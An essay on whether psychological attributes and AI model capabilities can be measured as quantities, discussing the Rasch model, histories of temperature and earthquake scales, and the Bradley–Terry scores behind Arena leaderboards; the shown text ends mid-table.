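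A good fit can also arise where there is no quantity. Psychometricians usually start with a large pool of items and discard those that fit badly, so the remaining items may fit because they were selected to. In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004), Michell describes a study in which he wrote attitude statements whose meanings put them in order but set no distances between them. People's answers fitted a strict model devised by the psychologist Clyde Coombs almost perfectly, and two later studies found the same. Michell argues that answers like these would probably fit a probabilistic model too, because such models tolerate more departures from the expected pattern. He also cites a textbook by Trevor Bond and Christine Fox, in which tasks based on Jean Piaget's stages of child development fit the Rasch model, although Piaget's theory contains no quantities.

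According to *Measurement and Mind*, Robert Wood showed in 1978 that the model fits simulated coin tosses very well. It can do this by giving every "person" the same ability and every "item" a difficulty equal to that ability, which makes each chance of success 50 per cent.

Rasch himself warned in 1961 that replacing observations with numerical parameters did not establish an interval scale, or even an appropriate order.

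### The Rasch paradox

Michell traces the Rasch model's distances to its assumption about error. In the version he uses, a person's performance on any attempt is her ability plus a random amount, and she succeeds if the total at least equals the task's difficulty. The model assumes that these random amounts follow a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution, and this curve converts a success rate into a distance.

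A different curve would produce different distances. Under the logistic distribution, a resident who succeeds 88 per cent of the time is twice as far above the task's difficulty as one who succeeds 73 per cent of the time. If the random amounts were spread evenly between two limits, she would be only about 1.65 times as far above it. Michell objects that psychometricians derive all their distances from the shape of the error, though they rarely know its true shape.

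Suppose carers could remove every source of random variation, such as poor sleep or a slippery floor. Each resident would always manage the tasks within her ability and always fail at the rest. The results would form a Guttman scale, which gives only a ranking. For example, let the difficulties of grooming, bathing and climbing stairs be 1, 2 and 3, and let three residents have abilities of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. If we changed the difficulty of the stairs to 30 and the highest ability to 40, every success and failure would stay the same.

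In the "Rasch paradox", better testing conditions would turn an apparent measurement into a mere ranking, whereas in other sciences removing error normally makes measurements more precise. Michell compares the situation to seeing planets around a star through a haze. If the planets disappeared when the haze cleared, astronomers would conclude that the haze had produced them. The problem also appears in practice. *Measurement and Mind* cites a 2007 paper by Klaus Kubinger and Clemens Draxler, who found that fitting the Rasch model breaks down on ideal Guttman data because the estimates are no longer unique.

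The paradox does not prove that there is no quantity. For example, a balance that shows only which of two parcels is heavier gives only a ranking in a perfectly still room. In a draughty room, it sometimes tips the wrong way, more often when the weights are close, so how often it errs provides information about the size of the difference. Weight is a quantity in both rooms, so the missing information in the still room shows only that the balance's results do not include the size of the differences.

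For weight, however, there is other evidence, because anyone can put two parcels on one side of a balance and see whether they match a third. Nobody has comparable evidence for functional independence. Michell draws the limited conclusion that if a quantity is visible only through error, psychometricians need additional evidence that it exists.

People who want only a ranking can avoid the problem by using a weaker model that Robert Mokken introduced in 1971. It assumes that the chance of passing each item rises with ability and that the curves for different items do not cross, but it does not specify their shape. The model orders people and items without assigning distances between them.

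### Replies to Michell

The psychometricians Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied in 2004 that scientists can never test a hypothesis on its own, a claim known as the Quine–Duhem thesis. The Rasch model combines several hypotheses: that the test depends on a single attribute, that this attribute explains all the systematic differences in performance, that the curve has a certain shape, and that the attribute is a quantity. If the data do not fit, any of these could be false. In the table of residents, for example, double cancellation might fail because Ada has a bad hip that affects her only on the stairs.

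Michell responds that when a test fails, scientists who are confident in the other hypotheses can still blame the remaining one. He looked at six textbooks to see what psychometricians do when their models do not fit. He found suggestions that the test might involve more than one attribute, or that some other assumption might be wrong, but none that the attribute might not be a quantity. The Quine–Duhem thesis explains why a failed test is hard to interpret, but it does not justify ignoring one of the possible explanations. Michell calls psychometrics "pathological science" because its practitioners accept a hypothesis without seriously testing it and do not acknowledge this.

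According to *Measurement and Mind*, another psychometrician, Andrew Kyngdon, argued in 2008 that the Rasch model assigns numbers to probabilities instead of to "empirical objects or events". If so, the interval scale is a feature of the model's numbers and not necessarily of the people. In a reply that year, Michell allowed that psychometricians might legitimately use the model to measure abilities if they had independent evidence that abilities were quantities.

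In 2011 Kyngdon checked data from the Lexile programme, which assesses reading ability, against the cancellation conditions. The data already fitted the Rasch model, but the conditions held only in certain circumstances. Kyngdon thought this suggested that reading ability is a quantity but that the theory behind the programme is incomplete. He also concluded that a good fit might indicate no more than an order, and so agreed with Michell that fit alone cannot establish a quantity.

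Mike Linacre, a leading advocate of Rasch's methods, rejects Michell's question. In an exchange published as Ward and Linacre (2013), *Rasch Forum Exchange about "Quantitative Attributes"*, Andrew Ward suggested that the model might be useless if an attribute is not a quantity. Linacre answered that the model needs only an order, so if an observer can say that the Pope is "nearer to God" than a certain Bishop Smith, researchers can construct measures of nearness to God. He holds that quantities do not exist naturally in any science and that people "always" construct them by applying a rule, such as the Metre Convention, the international treaty on units of length.

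The treaty is a poor example, because it settled only which unit countries would use. A different unit would have changed every length by the same factor, but not whether two rods laid end to end match a third. No similar fact connects the Pope's nearness to God with the bishop's. A rule can produce numbers from an order, as Rizza's recipe does for preferences. Linacre is more selective and uses tests of fit to show how closely observations match the ideal of an additive attribute, but the coin tosses and the Piagetian tasks show that a good fit proves little about whether an attribute is additive.

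### Three objections from Larroulet Philippi

Larroulet Philippi takes Michell's question seriously but finds three problems with the way he describes functional independence.

One objection concerns Michell's remark that there is no "homogeneous stuff" called independence. Many quantities are not stuff either. Gravitational force is not a substance, and neither is temperature when physicists define it as the average kinetic energy of particles. If Michell's argument depended on the remark, it would wrongly rule out these quantities too. But the argument requires only that the step from P1 to P2 differ in kind from the step from P2 to P3, so the objection applies more to Michell's wording than to his conclusion.

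The objection about completeness is more serious. Suppose a fourth resident, P4, can manage {grooming, bathing}, while P2 can manage {grooming, dressing}. Each can do something the other cannot, so by Michell's rule neither is more independent, and they are not equally independent either. Better information would not settle the ranking, because the carers already know exactly what both residents can do. Functional independence is therefore only partially ordered, although Michell had promised to show that it was an ordinal attribute, in which every pair has a ranking.

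A man with arthritic hands might manage the stairs but not his shirt buttons, and a woman with a bad hip might have the opposite problem. Neither can do everything the other can, so their abilities alone don't show who is more independent. Such cases could be common. Twelve tasks allow up to 4,096 combinations of abilities, although some may be physically impossible. At most 13 of these can be ranked so that each includes every ability in the one below it, from none of the tasks to all twelve.

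Michell has since adopted the weaker description. In 2020 he wrote that the results of psychological tests form a partial ordering, in which one person does better than another only by passing every item the other passed and at least one more. He added that psychometricians who assume a complete ranking have to attribute the unranked pairs to mistakes, such as a lucky guess or a careless slip. People do make such mistakes, but according to Michell there has been little research into how often.

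A partial order is even further from a quantity than a complete ranking is, so this change does not help anyone who believes that independence is a quantity. It also limits what a care home can do with the scale. If the home has one place in a programme for its least independent resident, inclusion may not identify a single person. The home could count tasks or give some tasks more weight than others, but then part of the ranking would come from the home's own rule. Binet and Simon similarly placed one boy above another because they valued judgment more than memory.

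Larroulet Philippi considers his remaining objection the most important. The objection is that functional independence is latent, meaning that it is an unobserved cause of what people can do. Psychologists can make the same reply about mathematical ability. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described attributes this way in 1955, and Benjamin Wright, a prominent supporter of the Rasch model, wrote of measuring "one invented dimension at a time". On this view, the difference in kind between dressing and bathing need not carry over to the attribute itself.

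Michell replies that nobody has explained how a uniform quantity could produce such varied abilities. But his own example of ice, water and steam suggests that one could. Similarly, a single quantity, together with other properties of a body, could leave one person able to bathe and another able only to dress.

The objection is more convincing for an ability such as reading than for functional independence. Suppose researchers discovered that people become unable to do the twelve tasks mainly because their legs weaken. Leg strength is a quantity, but it is not independence. Two people with equally strong legs could need different amounts of help if one had forgotten how to dress. In ordinary use, and in Michell's description, a person's independence consists of what she can do without help. In the case of reading, however, many psychologists already use the word "ability" for a hidden cause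 of performance.

A latent quantity needs a theory that could turn out to be wrong. Michell complains that psychological theories sometimes explain why one item is harder than another but never why it requires exactly twice as much ability. Larroulet Philippi agrees that such theories are rare and cites Charles Richter's work on earthquakes as an example of what they would have to do. He thinks parts of the Lexile programme come close in psychology, though he does not claim that it measures reading ability.

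The Lexile researchers specified in advance that a text's difficulty depends on the average length of its sentences and the rarity of its words. Other researchers can therefore check whether easy and difficult texts give the same estimate of a student's ability, and whether the ratio between two students' odds of answering correctly stays the same as the texts become harder. A comparable theory of functional independence might predict how much harder a staircase becomes to climb with each extra centimetre of step height. Researchers could then test the prediction on both strong and frail residents.

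## Temperature and earthquakes

People ranked temperatures and earthquakes long before anyone could measure them. Psychologists who hope to measure abilities often cite the history of temperature, but Larroulet Philippi thinks earthquakes are a closer comparison. In both cases scientists had to find evidence that the differences between levels were quantitative, and for earthquakes they also had to change what they meant by "size".

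### Thermoscopes and thermometers

A thermoscope shows which of two things is hotter. An early type was a glass bulb of air with a long neck standing in water. When the air got warmer, it expanded and pushed the water down the neck. People could use the height of the water to rank things from cold to hot, but not reliably, because changes in atmospheric pressure also moved the water.

Marking numbers along the neck does not turn a thermoscope into a thermometer. The French naturalist René-Antoine de Réaumur assigned 0 to the freezing point of water and 80 to its boiling point. He divided the space between them into equal parts, as Ksiazkiewicz describes in *Early Thermometers and Temperature Scales*. But equal lengths of glass stand for equal differences in temperature only if the liquid expands evenly as it warms. *Thermometer*, an entry in Charles Hutton's mathematical dictionary, reports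 that the German philosopher Christian Wolff thought the instruments people called thermometers were only thermoscopes.

Some disagreements between instruments had simple causes. Seventeenth-century makers struggled to get pure alcohol, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Thermometer & the Scientific Revolution*, and some 35 rival temperature scales were in use. A conversion table can convert readings between scales, but it cannot show which liquid expands evenly. Suppose mercury, alcohol and water thermometers each have 100 equal divisions between the freezing and boiling points of water. When the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads about 44 and the water about 26. All three still put temperatures in the same order, except just above freezing, where water shrinks as it warms.

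Nobody could settle the matter by comparing each liquid's readings with the true temperature, because finding the true temperature requires a thermometer. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc of Geneva mixed hot and cold water instead. If each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, equal weights of water at 0 and 100 should produce a mixture at 50, and the mercury thermometer's reading came closest to this. But someone who trusted the water thermometer could reject that assumption and say that the mixture was really at 26 and that cold water needs more heat per degree than hot water.

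### Joseph Black on heat

Sherry (2011) argues in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* that the Scottish chemist Joseph Black's work around 1760 made it possible to distinguish thermometers from thermoscopes. People had commonly confused temperature with heat until Black separated the two. Melting ice takes in heat without getting warmer, and the same amount of heat warms a pound of mercury much more than a pound of water.

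This gave differences in temperature a place in a law. If no heat escapes when two bodies are put together, the warmer one loses as much as the cooler one gains. In modern notation,

m₁c₁(T₁ − T) = m₂c₂(T − T₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the bodies, c₁ and c₂ are their capacities for heat, T₁ and T₂ are their starting temperatures and T is the temperature they both reach. An experimenter can work out the ratio of the two capacities from one mixture and then predict the results of others. For example, equal weights of water at 20 and 60 degrees should settle at 40, and doubling the amount of hot water should raise the result to about 47. An order-preserving relabelling of the thermometer would generally spoil these predictions, because they depend on the sizes of the differences.

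We cannot add temperatures the way we add lengths by laying rods end to end, so the evidence that temperature is measurable has to be indirect. The law of mixtures provides some, but it relies on assumptions about heat capacities.

Later scientists relied less on any one assumption by comparing instruments that work in different ways. Lecture notes from NYU on *Inventing Temperature*, a 2004 history by the philosopher Hasok Chang, describe the search for the freezing point of mercury. Experimenters put a mercury thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury and cooled both. The mercury in the cylinder froze first, and the thermometer read −40°C. But the experimenters could not be sure that mercury contracts evenly at such temperatures.

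In 1837 the French physicist Claude Pouillet measured a temperature of −40.5°C with a thermocouple, a device that produces an electric current when the junctions between its two metals are at different temperatures. He had already checked it against a thermometer based on the expansion of air. Six alcohol thermometers read within half a degree of the thermocouple's reading.

Such close agreement would be a surprising coincidence if the spacing of the degrees came from the peculiarities of a single material. It doesn't prove that the degrees are equal, since the instruments would still agree if someone relabeled them all in the same way. But with that relabeling, air would no longer expand evenly with temperature, and the law of mixtures would lose its simple form.

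Scientists took centuries to establish that temperature is a quantity, and no single experiment settled it. Larroulet Philippi, drawing on Chang and Sherry, describes how scientists proposed relations between temperature and other quantities, protected their instruments from outside influences and used the readings to make predictions. As more of the predictions succeeded, they had more reason to trust the distances between points on the scale.

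### Earthquake intensity

The first widely used earthquake scales ranked intensity, or how severely an earthquake affects a particular place. The Rossi–Forel scale has ten levels, with criteria ranging from seismograph readings to "general panic" and a "great disaster" (Ohnesorge, 2025, *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*). The Mercalli scale similarly combines effects on people, buildings and the ground, such as alarm, falling plaster and cracks in the earth.

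These effects differ in kind, so there is no obvious way to tell whether the step from mild shaking to falling plaster is larger than the step from falling plaster to cracks in the ground. Even the ranking is imperfect, because seismologists soon found that seismographs, people's reactions and damage to buildings could indicate different levels for the same earthquake at the same place. For example, people in a town with strong buildings might panic even though no plaster falls.

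### Richter's magnitude

The American seismologist Charles Richter wanted to give each earthquake a single number that did not depend on where people felt it. Many earthquakes in southern California occurred under the sea or in areas where almost nobody lived, so reports of their effects were of little use. In *An Instrumental Earthquake Magnitude Scale*, Richter (1935) therefore based his number on seismograph traces, and he called it "magnitude" to distinguish it from intensity.

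Richter reasoned that if two earthquakes started at the same place and differed only in size, one trace should be an enlarged copy of the other at any station, and the enlargement should be the same at every station. He assumed this was roughly true even of earthquakes in different places, provided the seismographs were at equal distances from them. For example, if one earthquake produces a trace of 5 millimetres at 75 kilometres and another produces a trace of 15 millimetres at the same distance, the second earthquake's trace should also be three times as high as the first's at 200 kilometres.

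To correct for distance, Richter studied a group of earthquakes from January 1932. He plotted the logarithm of the maximum height of each trace against the distance from the epicentre, the point on the surface directly above the source. The curves for different earthquakes were roughly parallel. A constant gap between two logarithms means a constant ratio between the heights, so this was what he expected. He combined the curves into one, which gives the height A₀(d) that a standard earthquake would produce at distance d. If an earthquake produces a trace of height A at that distance, its magnitude is

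M = log₁₀[A / A₀(d)] = log₁₀ A − log₁₀ A₀(d).

Richter chose a standard earthquake that would produce a trace 0.001 millimetres high at 100 kilometres. A trace of 1 millimetre at that distance is a thousand times as high, so the magnitude is 3. At 225 kilometres, log₁₀ A₀ is −3.68. The logarithm of a 5-millimetre trace is 0.70, so the magnitude of an earthquake that produces one at that distance is 0.70 + 3.68 = 4.38. Each additional unit of magnitude means a trace ten times as high at the same distance.

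If magnitude is a property of the earthquake and the distance correction is right, the records from every station should give the same magnitude. On 15 February 1932, six stations between 39 and 345 kilometres from an earthquake recorded traces 0.2 to 6 millimetres high. The highest trace was thirty times the lowest, but after the distance correction the magnitudes all fell between 3.13 and 3.54. The remaining difference of 0.41 corresponds to a factor of about 2.6 in trace height.

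Richter also used records from 44 to 530 kilometres away to check 21 earthquakes that his colleague Beno Gutenberg had located with unusual accuracy. The magnitudes for each earthquake were close to their average. One instrument regularly gave magnitudes about 0.4 too high, so he could correct them by subtracting that amount.

The ratio between the traces of two earthquakes should also be the same at every distance. Subtracting one magnitude from the other gives

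M₁ − M₂ = log₁₀(A₁ / A₂),

where A₁ and A₂ are the heights at the same distance. The correction A₀(d) has cancelled out, so an error in Richter's table could not affect this comparison. The prediction could still have failed. If the waves from large earthquakes had faded much faster than those from small ones, the curves would not have been parallel and no single table could have corrected them all.

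Richter neither expected nor needed much precision. Magnitudes from different stations normally agreed to within one unit, and he published them to the nearest half unit. He also listed the reasons for the remaining disagreement, including differences in the ground, the depth of the source and how the earthquake started, which gave seismologists specific errors to investigate.

### Why seismologists replaced the Richter scale

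The original scale applied only to southern California, where most earthquakes started at a depth of about 15 kilometres. Richter and Gutenberg later extended it to the rest of the world by modelling the effects of depth, types of wave, instruments and the earth's internal structure. Researchers re-examined the distance correction even for California. *The Richter scale*, a paper in the US Geological Survey's catalogue, describes a new analysis of over 9,000 readings from almost 1,000 earthquakes.

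The scale also levels off at around magnitude 7, so it cannot properly distinguish between larger earthquakes, according to *Why Seismologists Moved From Richter to Moment Magnitude* by the seismic monitoring company QuakeLogic. Richter had expected the opposite error. He thought the long waves from strong earthquakes would exaggerate their traces and make the difference from weaker earthquakes look too large.

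Richter's numbers also had no physical unit. He admitted that his definition was partly arbitrary and would have preferred a scale that referred directly to energy. The Japanese seismologist Keiiti Aki came much closer to that goal with the seismic moment, which is the area of the fault that slips times the distance it slips times the rigidity of the rock. If the area and rigidity stay the same, doubling the slip doubles the moment. Seismologists can estimate the moment from seismic waves, and a scale based on it, introduced in 1979, became the global standard.

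Intensity scales are still used because magnitude and moment do not measure how badly an earthquake shook a given town. A large earthquake far out at sea might do less damage than a moderate one beneath a city. Intensity maps help officials decide where to strengthen buildings or move people out of danger. Ohnesorge writes that seismologists in the twenty-first century had to revive scales based on people's reports to make progress in reducing earthquake risks.

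According to Ohnesorge, seismologists had studied intensity for about a century without clear progress towards making it a quantity. They never showed that the levels of the Mercalli scale are equally spaced. Instead, they redefined an earthquake's "size" as its size at the source, which they could measure. The new number was less useful to people who wanted to know how dangerous an earthquake would be where they lived.

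### Quantity as a working hypothesis

Optimists about psychological measurement find these histories encouraging. They accept that current tests do not measure abilities, but they treat the claim that an ability is a quantity as a working hypothesis. Researchers use it to make predictions and adjust their confidence in it according to the results. In 2013, Jackson Stenner, who helped develop the Lexile reading programme, and his colleagues wrote that no attribute in the history of science was "born quantitative".

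The histories of temperature and earthquake measurement show that research can begin before anyone has proved that an attribute is quantitative. Réaumur divided his scale into equal parts before anyone had good evidence that they marked equal differences in temperature, and Richter assumed a constant ratio that he knew could hold only roughly. If they had waited for proof, they could not have made the predictions that later scientists tested.

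Michell replies that success in measuring temperature does not show that every attribute with degrees is a quantity. Optimists have also chosen their examples from the successes. The century of work on earthquake intensity should count too, and it would be a discouraging precedent for a depression scale that combines sleeplessness, sadness and loss of appetite.

The histories show what kind of evidence would support the hypothesis. Ohnesorge looks for distances that stay stable under controlled conditions and agree closely across different instruments. He adds that in many successful cases the scale also helped scientists discover something new, as the moment scale did with details of the earth's interior. He finds no such evidence for existing measures of well-being or mental health. Larroulet Philippi adds that psychologists should be revising their theories and instruments in response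 to such tests, as seismologists did.

Sherry made no promises about what psychologists would achieve. He ended his article by saying that they could compare their accomplishments with Black's and be either encouraged or discouraged.

### Trendler on experimental control

Günter Trendler is more pessimistic than Michell. He argued in 2009 that nobody can measure psychological attributes, because psychologists cannot control them well enough to discover the necessary laws. The physicist Georg Ohm, for example, needed a steady source of electricity to find the law named after him. His batteries varied in strength, so he used a thermocouple with one junction in boiling water and the other in melting ice. A psychologist has no comparable way to set a person's anxiety to a chosen level and hold it there while changing something else.

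Trendler added in 2019 that conjoint measurement, which starts from comparisons of order, does not avoid this problem. In his view, if scientists cannot physically add amounts of an attribute, they can determine it only by using other quantities, as they determine temperature from the volume of mercury.

*Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, drew a sharp objection from a reader. Trendler seems to require that equal degrees of an attribute always produce equal readings, and two equally able people can get different test scores. But the needles on Ohm's instruments never pointed in exactly the same direction twice either, and if random variation ruled out measurement, physicists could not measure anything. Trendler's argument is stronger for systematic influences, such as a person's motivation, which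 do not average out over repeated tests.

Markus and Borsboom, in *The cat came back* (2012), object that Trendler seems to conflate what must be true with what researchers must know. An ability could be a quantity even if no experiment were good enough to reveal it. Michell also disagrees with Trendler, and maintains in *Conjoint measurement underdone* (2019) that psychologists can use conjoint measurement to investigate whether their attributes are quantities. He considers this an open question that psychologists have neglected, while Trendler thinks they have no means of answering it.

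The measurement of earthquakes counts against the strongest version of Trendler's argument. Seismologists could not produce earthquakes of a chosen size or hold the earth's crust constant, so they had to correct for disturbances afterwards. But they had advantages that psychologists lack. Several stations could record the same earthquake, whereas a person who takes several tests may get tired or learn from the earlier ones. The height of a seismograph trace was also already a quantity, while each test answer is only right or wrong.

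In *Measurement in psychology*, a reply to his critics, Trendler took particular interest in Andrew Kyngdon's claim that psychologists may already have measured something. Trendler conceded that if Kyngdon were right, the long dispute would be over.

### The Lexile reading programme

Lexile, whose data Kyngdon had checked against the cancellation conditions, is one of the few psychological programmes to allow tests like Richter's. Its developers think of reading ability as whatever affects a person's chance of answering correctly once the difficulty of the text is fixed. The Rasch model then has the same form as Richter's definition:

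log A = M + log A₀(d) for earthquakes, and log(odds of success) = θ − δ for reading.

In each equation, researchers observe the left-hand side and explain it by the attribute they want to measure (M or θ) and something they have to correct for. The tests match as well:

| | Earthquakes | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Height of the trace | Odds of a correct answer |
| Correction | Distance from the epicentre | Difficulty of the text |
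| First test | Stations at different distances find the same magnitude | Easy and hard texts give a student the same ability |
| Second test | The ratio of two earthquakes' traces is the same at every distance | The ratio of two students' odds is the same at every difficulty |

Suppose one student answers 75 per cent of the questions on a text correctly and another answers 50 per cent. Their odds of success are 3 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the first student's odds are three times the second's. Under the model, that ratio should stay the same on a harder text. If the first student's success rate falls to 50 per cent, the second's should fall to 25 per cent, or odds of 1 to 3. A rate of 35 per cent over many questions would count against the model.

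Most users of the Rasch model estimate each question's difficulty from the same answers they want to explain. This is like estimating a seismic station's distance from an earthquake using the height of its trace. The Lexile researchers instead calculate difficulty from the text itself, using sentence length to represent the demand on working memory and word rarity to represent vocabulary. Because this calculation doesn't depend on the answers, a wrong prediction can reveal a mistake in their theory.

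The two features are rough indicators, since a short sentence of common words can still be hard to understand. Larroulet Philippi does not present the programme's choice of equation, or the tests it has performed, as a model for others. He also mentions the work of Susan Embretson, who derives the difficulty of questions from theories of how people think through them.

Lexile's observations are also weaker than Richter's. Richter could read the height of a trace directly, but a reader's odds of success have to be estimated from many right and wrong answers, so the distances between readers still depend on how often they make mistakes. Seismologists eventually connected their numbers to the slip of a fault. The Lexile equation explains why one text is harder than another, but it does not identify a quantity that one reader could have twice as much of as another.

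## AI leaderboards built from pairwise votes

The best-known public ranking of AI models uses an equation of the same form as the Rasch model, but it compares two AI models instead of a person's ability and a question's difficulty. People vote for the better of two models' answers to the same prompt, and a formula turns the votes into a score for every model, which puts all the models in a single order. Whether AI models have such an order is a separate question. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that numbers can represent "at least as capable as" only if that relation satisfies conditions such as transitivity.

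### How Arena collects votes

Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, is a website where anyone can type a prompt and get answers from two anonymous AI models. The user votes for one answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad. LMArena presented the anonymity and the variety of prompts and users as ways to reduce bias. By 21 August 2026, the main text leaderboard covered 394 models and more than 7.9 million votes, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026).

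Anyone who visits the site can vote and ask whatever they like. The published data do not identify voters, and one person can vote many times, as Moondra, Lanka and colleagues point out in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026). The paper's sample of about 109,000 votes includes prompts in 116 languages.

Many votes have no winner. In the sample behind *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 18.7 per cent of votes were ties and 17.0 per cent were "both are bad". The scores depend only on which answer did better, so they do not measure whether either answer was good.

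*AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in the overall table for the last week of November 2026, with 1527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tenth, with 1501. The margins of error in the top ten ranged from 3 to 10 points.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Arena calculates its scores with a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor X a positive strength w_X and assumes that the odds of A beating B are the ratio of their strengths:

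odds(A beats B) = w_A / w_B, so P(A beats B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B).

A computer finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Arena then reports them on a logarithmic scale, on which a model's score is s = 400 log₁₀ w plus a constant. In terms of scores,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s_A − s_B)/400)).

A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the higher-rated model. A gap of 100 points means odds of 10^0.25, or about 1.78 to 1, which is a win rate of 1.78/2.78 = 64 per cent. The 26-point gap between first and tenth place in November means a predicted win rate of only 54 per cent.

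If every model has a single strength, odds must multiply:

odds(A beats C) = w_A / w_C = (w_A / w_B) × (w_B / w_C).

So if A beats B 2 to 1 and B beats C 2 to 1, A must beat C 4 to 1. In points, two gaps of about 120 add up to one of about 241. Conversely, if odds multiply this way for every three models, we can choose any model R as a reference and let w_X be the odds that X beats R. The odds that A beats B are then the odds that A beats R times the odds that R beats B, which is w_A / w_B. The product rule and the assumption of one score per model are therefore equivalent.

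### Testing the product rule

The product rule tests for additive structure, much like checking that two rods laid end to end match a third. Each of the three odds comes from separate votes, so the rule can fail. If A beat C only 3 to 1, for example, no three scores would fit the odds.

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. For each pair of models with at least three opponents in common, they compared the odds in direct votes with the odds implied by the two models' results against those opponents. If the rule holds, plotting the direct log-odds against the implied log-odds should give a slope of 1. For models from different companies, the slope was 0.99.

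This is an average, so some trios may still break the rule. The variance of the votes was about 1.7 times what chance alone would produce.

The rule failed for closely related models. The log-odds between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted. They were 1.26 times as large for two sizes of the same generation and 1.12 times as large for other pairs of models from the same company. For example, the larger Llama 3 model beat the smaller one in 64.7 per cent of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3 per cent. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, the multipliers were also above 1, at 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17.

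One likely reason is that near-copies differ in only a few details, so the better one wins more consistently than it would against a very different model. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a different reason to expect failures. A result near 50–50 may mean two answers are equally good, or that voters hardly read them. If inattention were the main problem, votes between similar models should be less decisive than predicted. Bakshi and colleagues found that voters called more ties between related models, but were more decisive when they chose a winner.

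### A quantity of winning votes

The result for unrelated models is better evidence of a quantity than a good fit to the Rasch model usually is, because the direct votes are separate from the votes used to predict them. But the quantity is a tendency to win votes in this pool, and it can change even if the models stay the same.

Suppose the odds are 2 to 1 that A beats B, 2 to 1 that B beats C and 4 to 1 that A beats C, which satisfies the rule. Then the number of prompts doubles, and the new ones are so easy that each model wins half the votes on them. A's win rate falls from 67 to 58 per cent against B and from 80 to 65 per cent against C. The gap between A and C shrinks from 241 points to 108, although no model's capability has changed.

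The product rule now fails as well. A beats B by 7 to 5, and B beats C by the same odds. Under the product rule, A would beat C by 1.96 to 1, but the actual odds are 13 to 7, or about 1.86 to 1.

The distances also depend on disagreement, as in the Rasch paradox. If every voter preferred A to B on every prompt, the odds would have no finite value, and the votes would show only that A ranks higher. This is a problem for anyone who reads the score as an amount of capability, but not for anyone who reads it as a description of how often models win votes, because varied prompts and tastes are part of what it then describes.

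### Cycles among models

Models could also fail to form a single order because of a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, because each model would need a higher score than the one it usually beats.

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) gives an example of a cycle in early Arena data, among RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-Snoozy. One cycle is weak evidence, however, because if three models are equally good and an odd number of people vote on each pair, the majorities will form a cycle a quarter of the time by chance.

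A better test is whether allowing for cycles improves predictions of new votes. Bakshi and colleagues tried a formula that allows for them, and it reduced the average prediction error by at most about 0.02 per cent. Its predictions were worse than Bradley–Terry's on pairs that were not in the data used to fit it.

Cycles are easier to find when an AI model does the judging. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues had two OpenAI models compare answers from several trios of AI models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4 to 8 per cent of prompts, depending on the trio, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21 to 23 per cent. But when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the prompts, they found no cycles among 20 models. Arena's voters could be similarly inconsistent on single prompts, but its data would not show this, because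 each prompt normally gets only one comparison.

Cycles are also common when performance measures take the place of voters. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes an analysis of MMLU, a test with questions in 57 subjects. The analysis compared models in pairs on three measures at a time, and the model that did better on most of them won. In 51 subjects, at least one trio of models formed a cycle. The measures included running time and output length as well as accuracy, so a slow, accurate model could lose to a fast, less accurate one. The total of 51 is less surprising given that a subject counted if any combination of models and measures produced a cycle.

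### Different orders for different tasks

Even without cycles, one order may not hold for every kind of prompt. Arena publishes separate tables for some tasks, including front-end coding, which means building the part of a website or program that users see. These four models were in the top ten of both tables in November:

| Model | Overall | Front-end coding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1st, 1527 ± 10 | 4th, 1769 ± 15 |
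| Gemini 4 Neon | 3rd, 1512 ± 8 | 5th, 1765 ± 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5th, 1507 ± 6 | 2nd, 1820 ± 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8th, 1502 ± 8 | 1st, 1822 ± 15 |

Carbon was 25 points ahead of Fable overall and 53 points behind it in front-end coding, and the margins of error do not overlap in either table. Part of the change may come from running the two Claude models at different levels of reasoning effort in the two tables. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports a similar reversal in October that this difference can't explain. Moonshot's Kimi K3 Max was 16 points ahead of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max in general coding but 18 points behind it in front-end coding. The front-end gap is small enough that it may be due to chance.

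The order may also depend on style. *RSI Arena* (2026) notes that people prefer longer answers with more formatting. Arena's formula therefore corrects for differences in length and layout, and the corrected table has been the default since May 2025. Its scores predict the win rate between two answers in the same style, so a user who likes headings and lists might do better with the uncorrected table.

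Moondra and colleagues found even larger changes between languages. Grok 4, one of the top five models overall, came last of 52 for prompts in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. They also found that 72 per cent of decisive votes cancelled out, because someone else had voted the opposite way on the same two models.

These results are less dramatic than they look. If the better model in every pair won 64 per cent of the votes, the 36 per cent cast for the worse model would cancel an equal number cast for the better one, so 72 per cent of the votes would cancel out even if all the voters had the same tastes. The researchers also fitted rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes and tested each ranking on the same votes used to fit it. With 52 models and so few votes, a ranking can fit well by chance.

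### A partial order of AI models

Suppose three models have the following order on each of three tasks:

| Task | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Translation | B | C | A |
| Letter writing | C | A | B |

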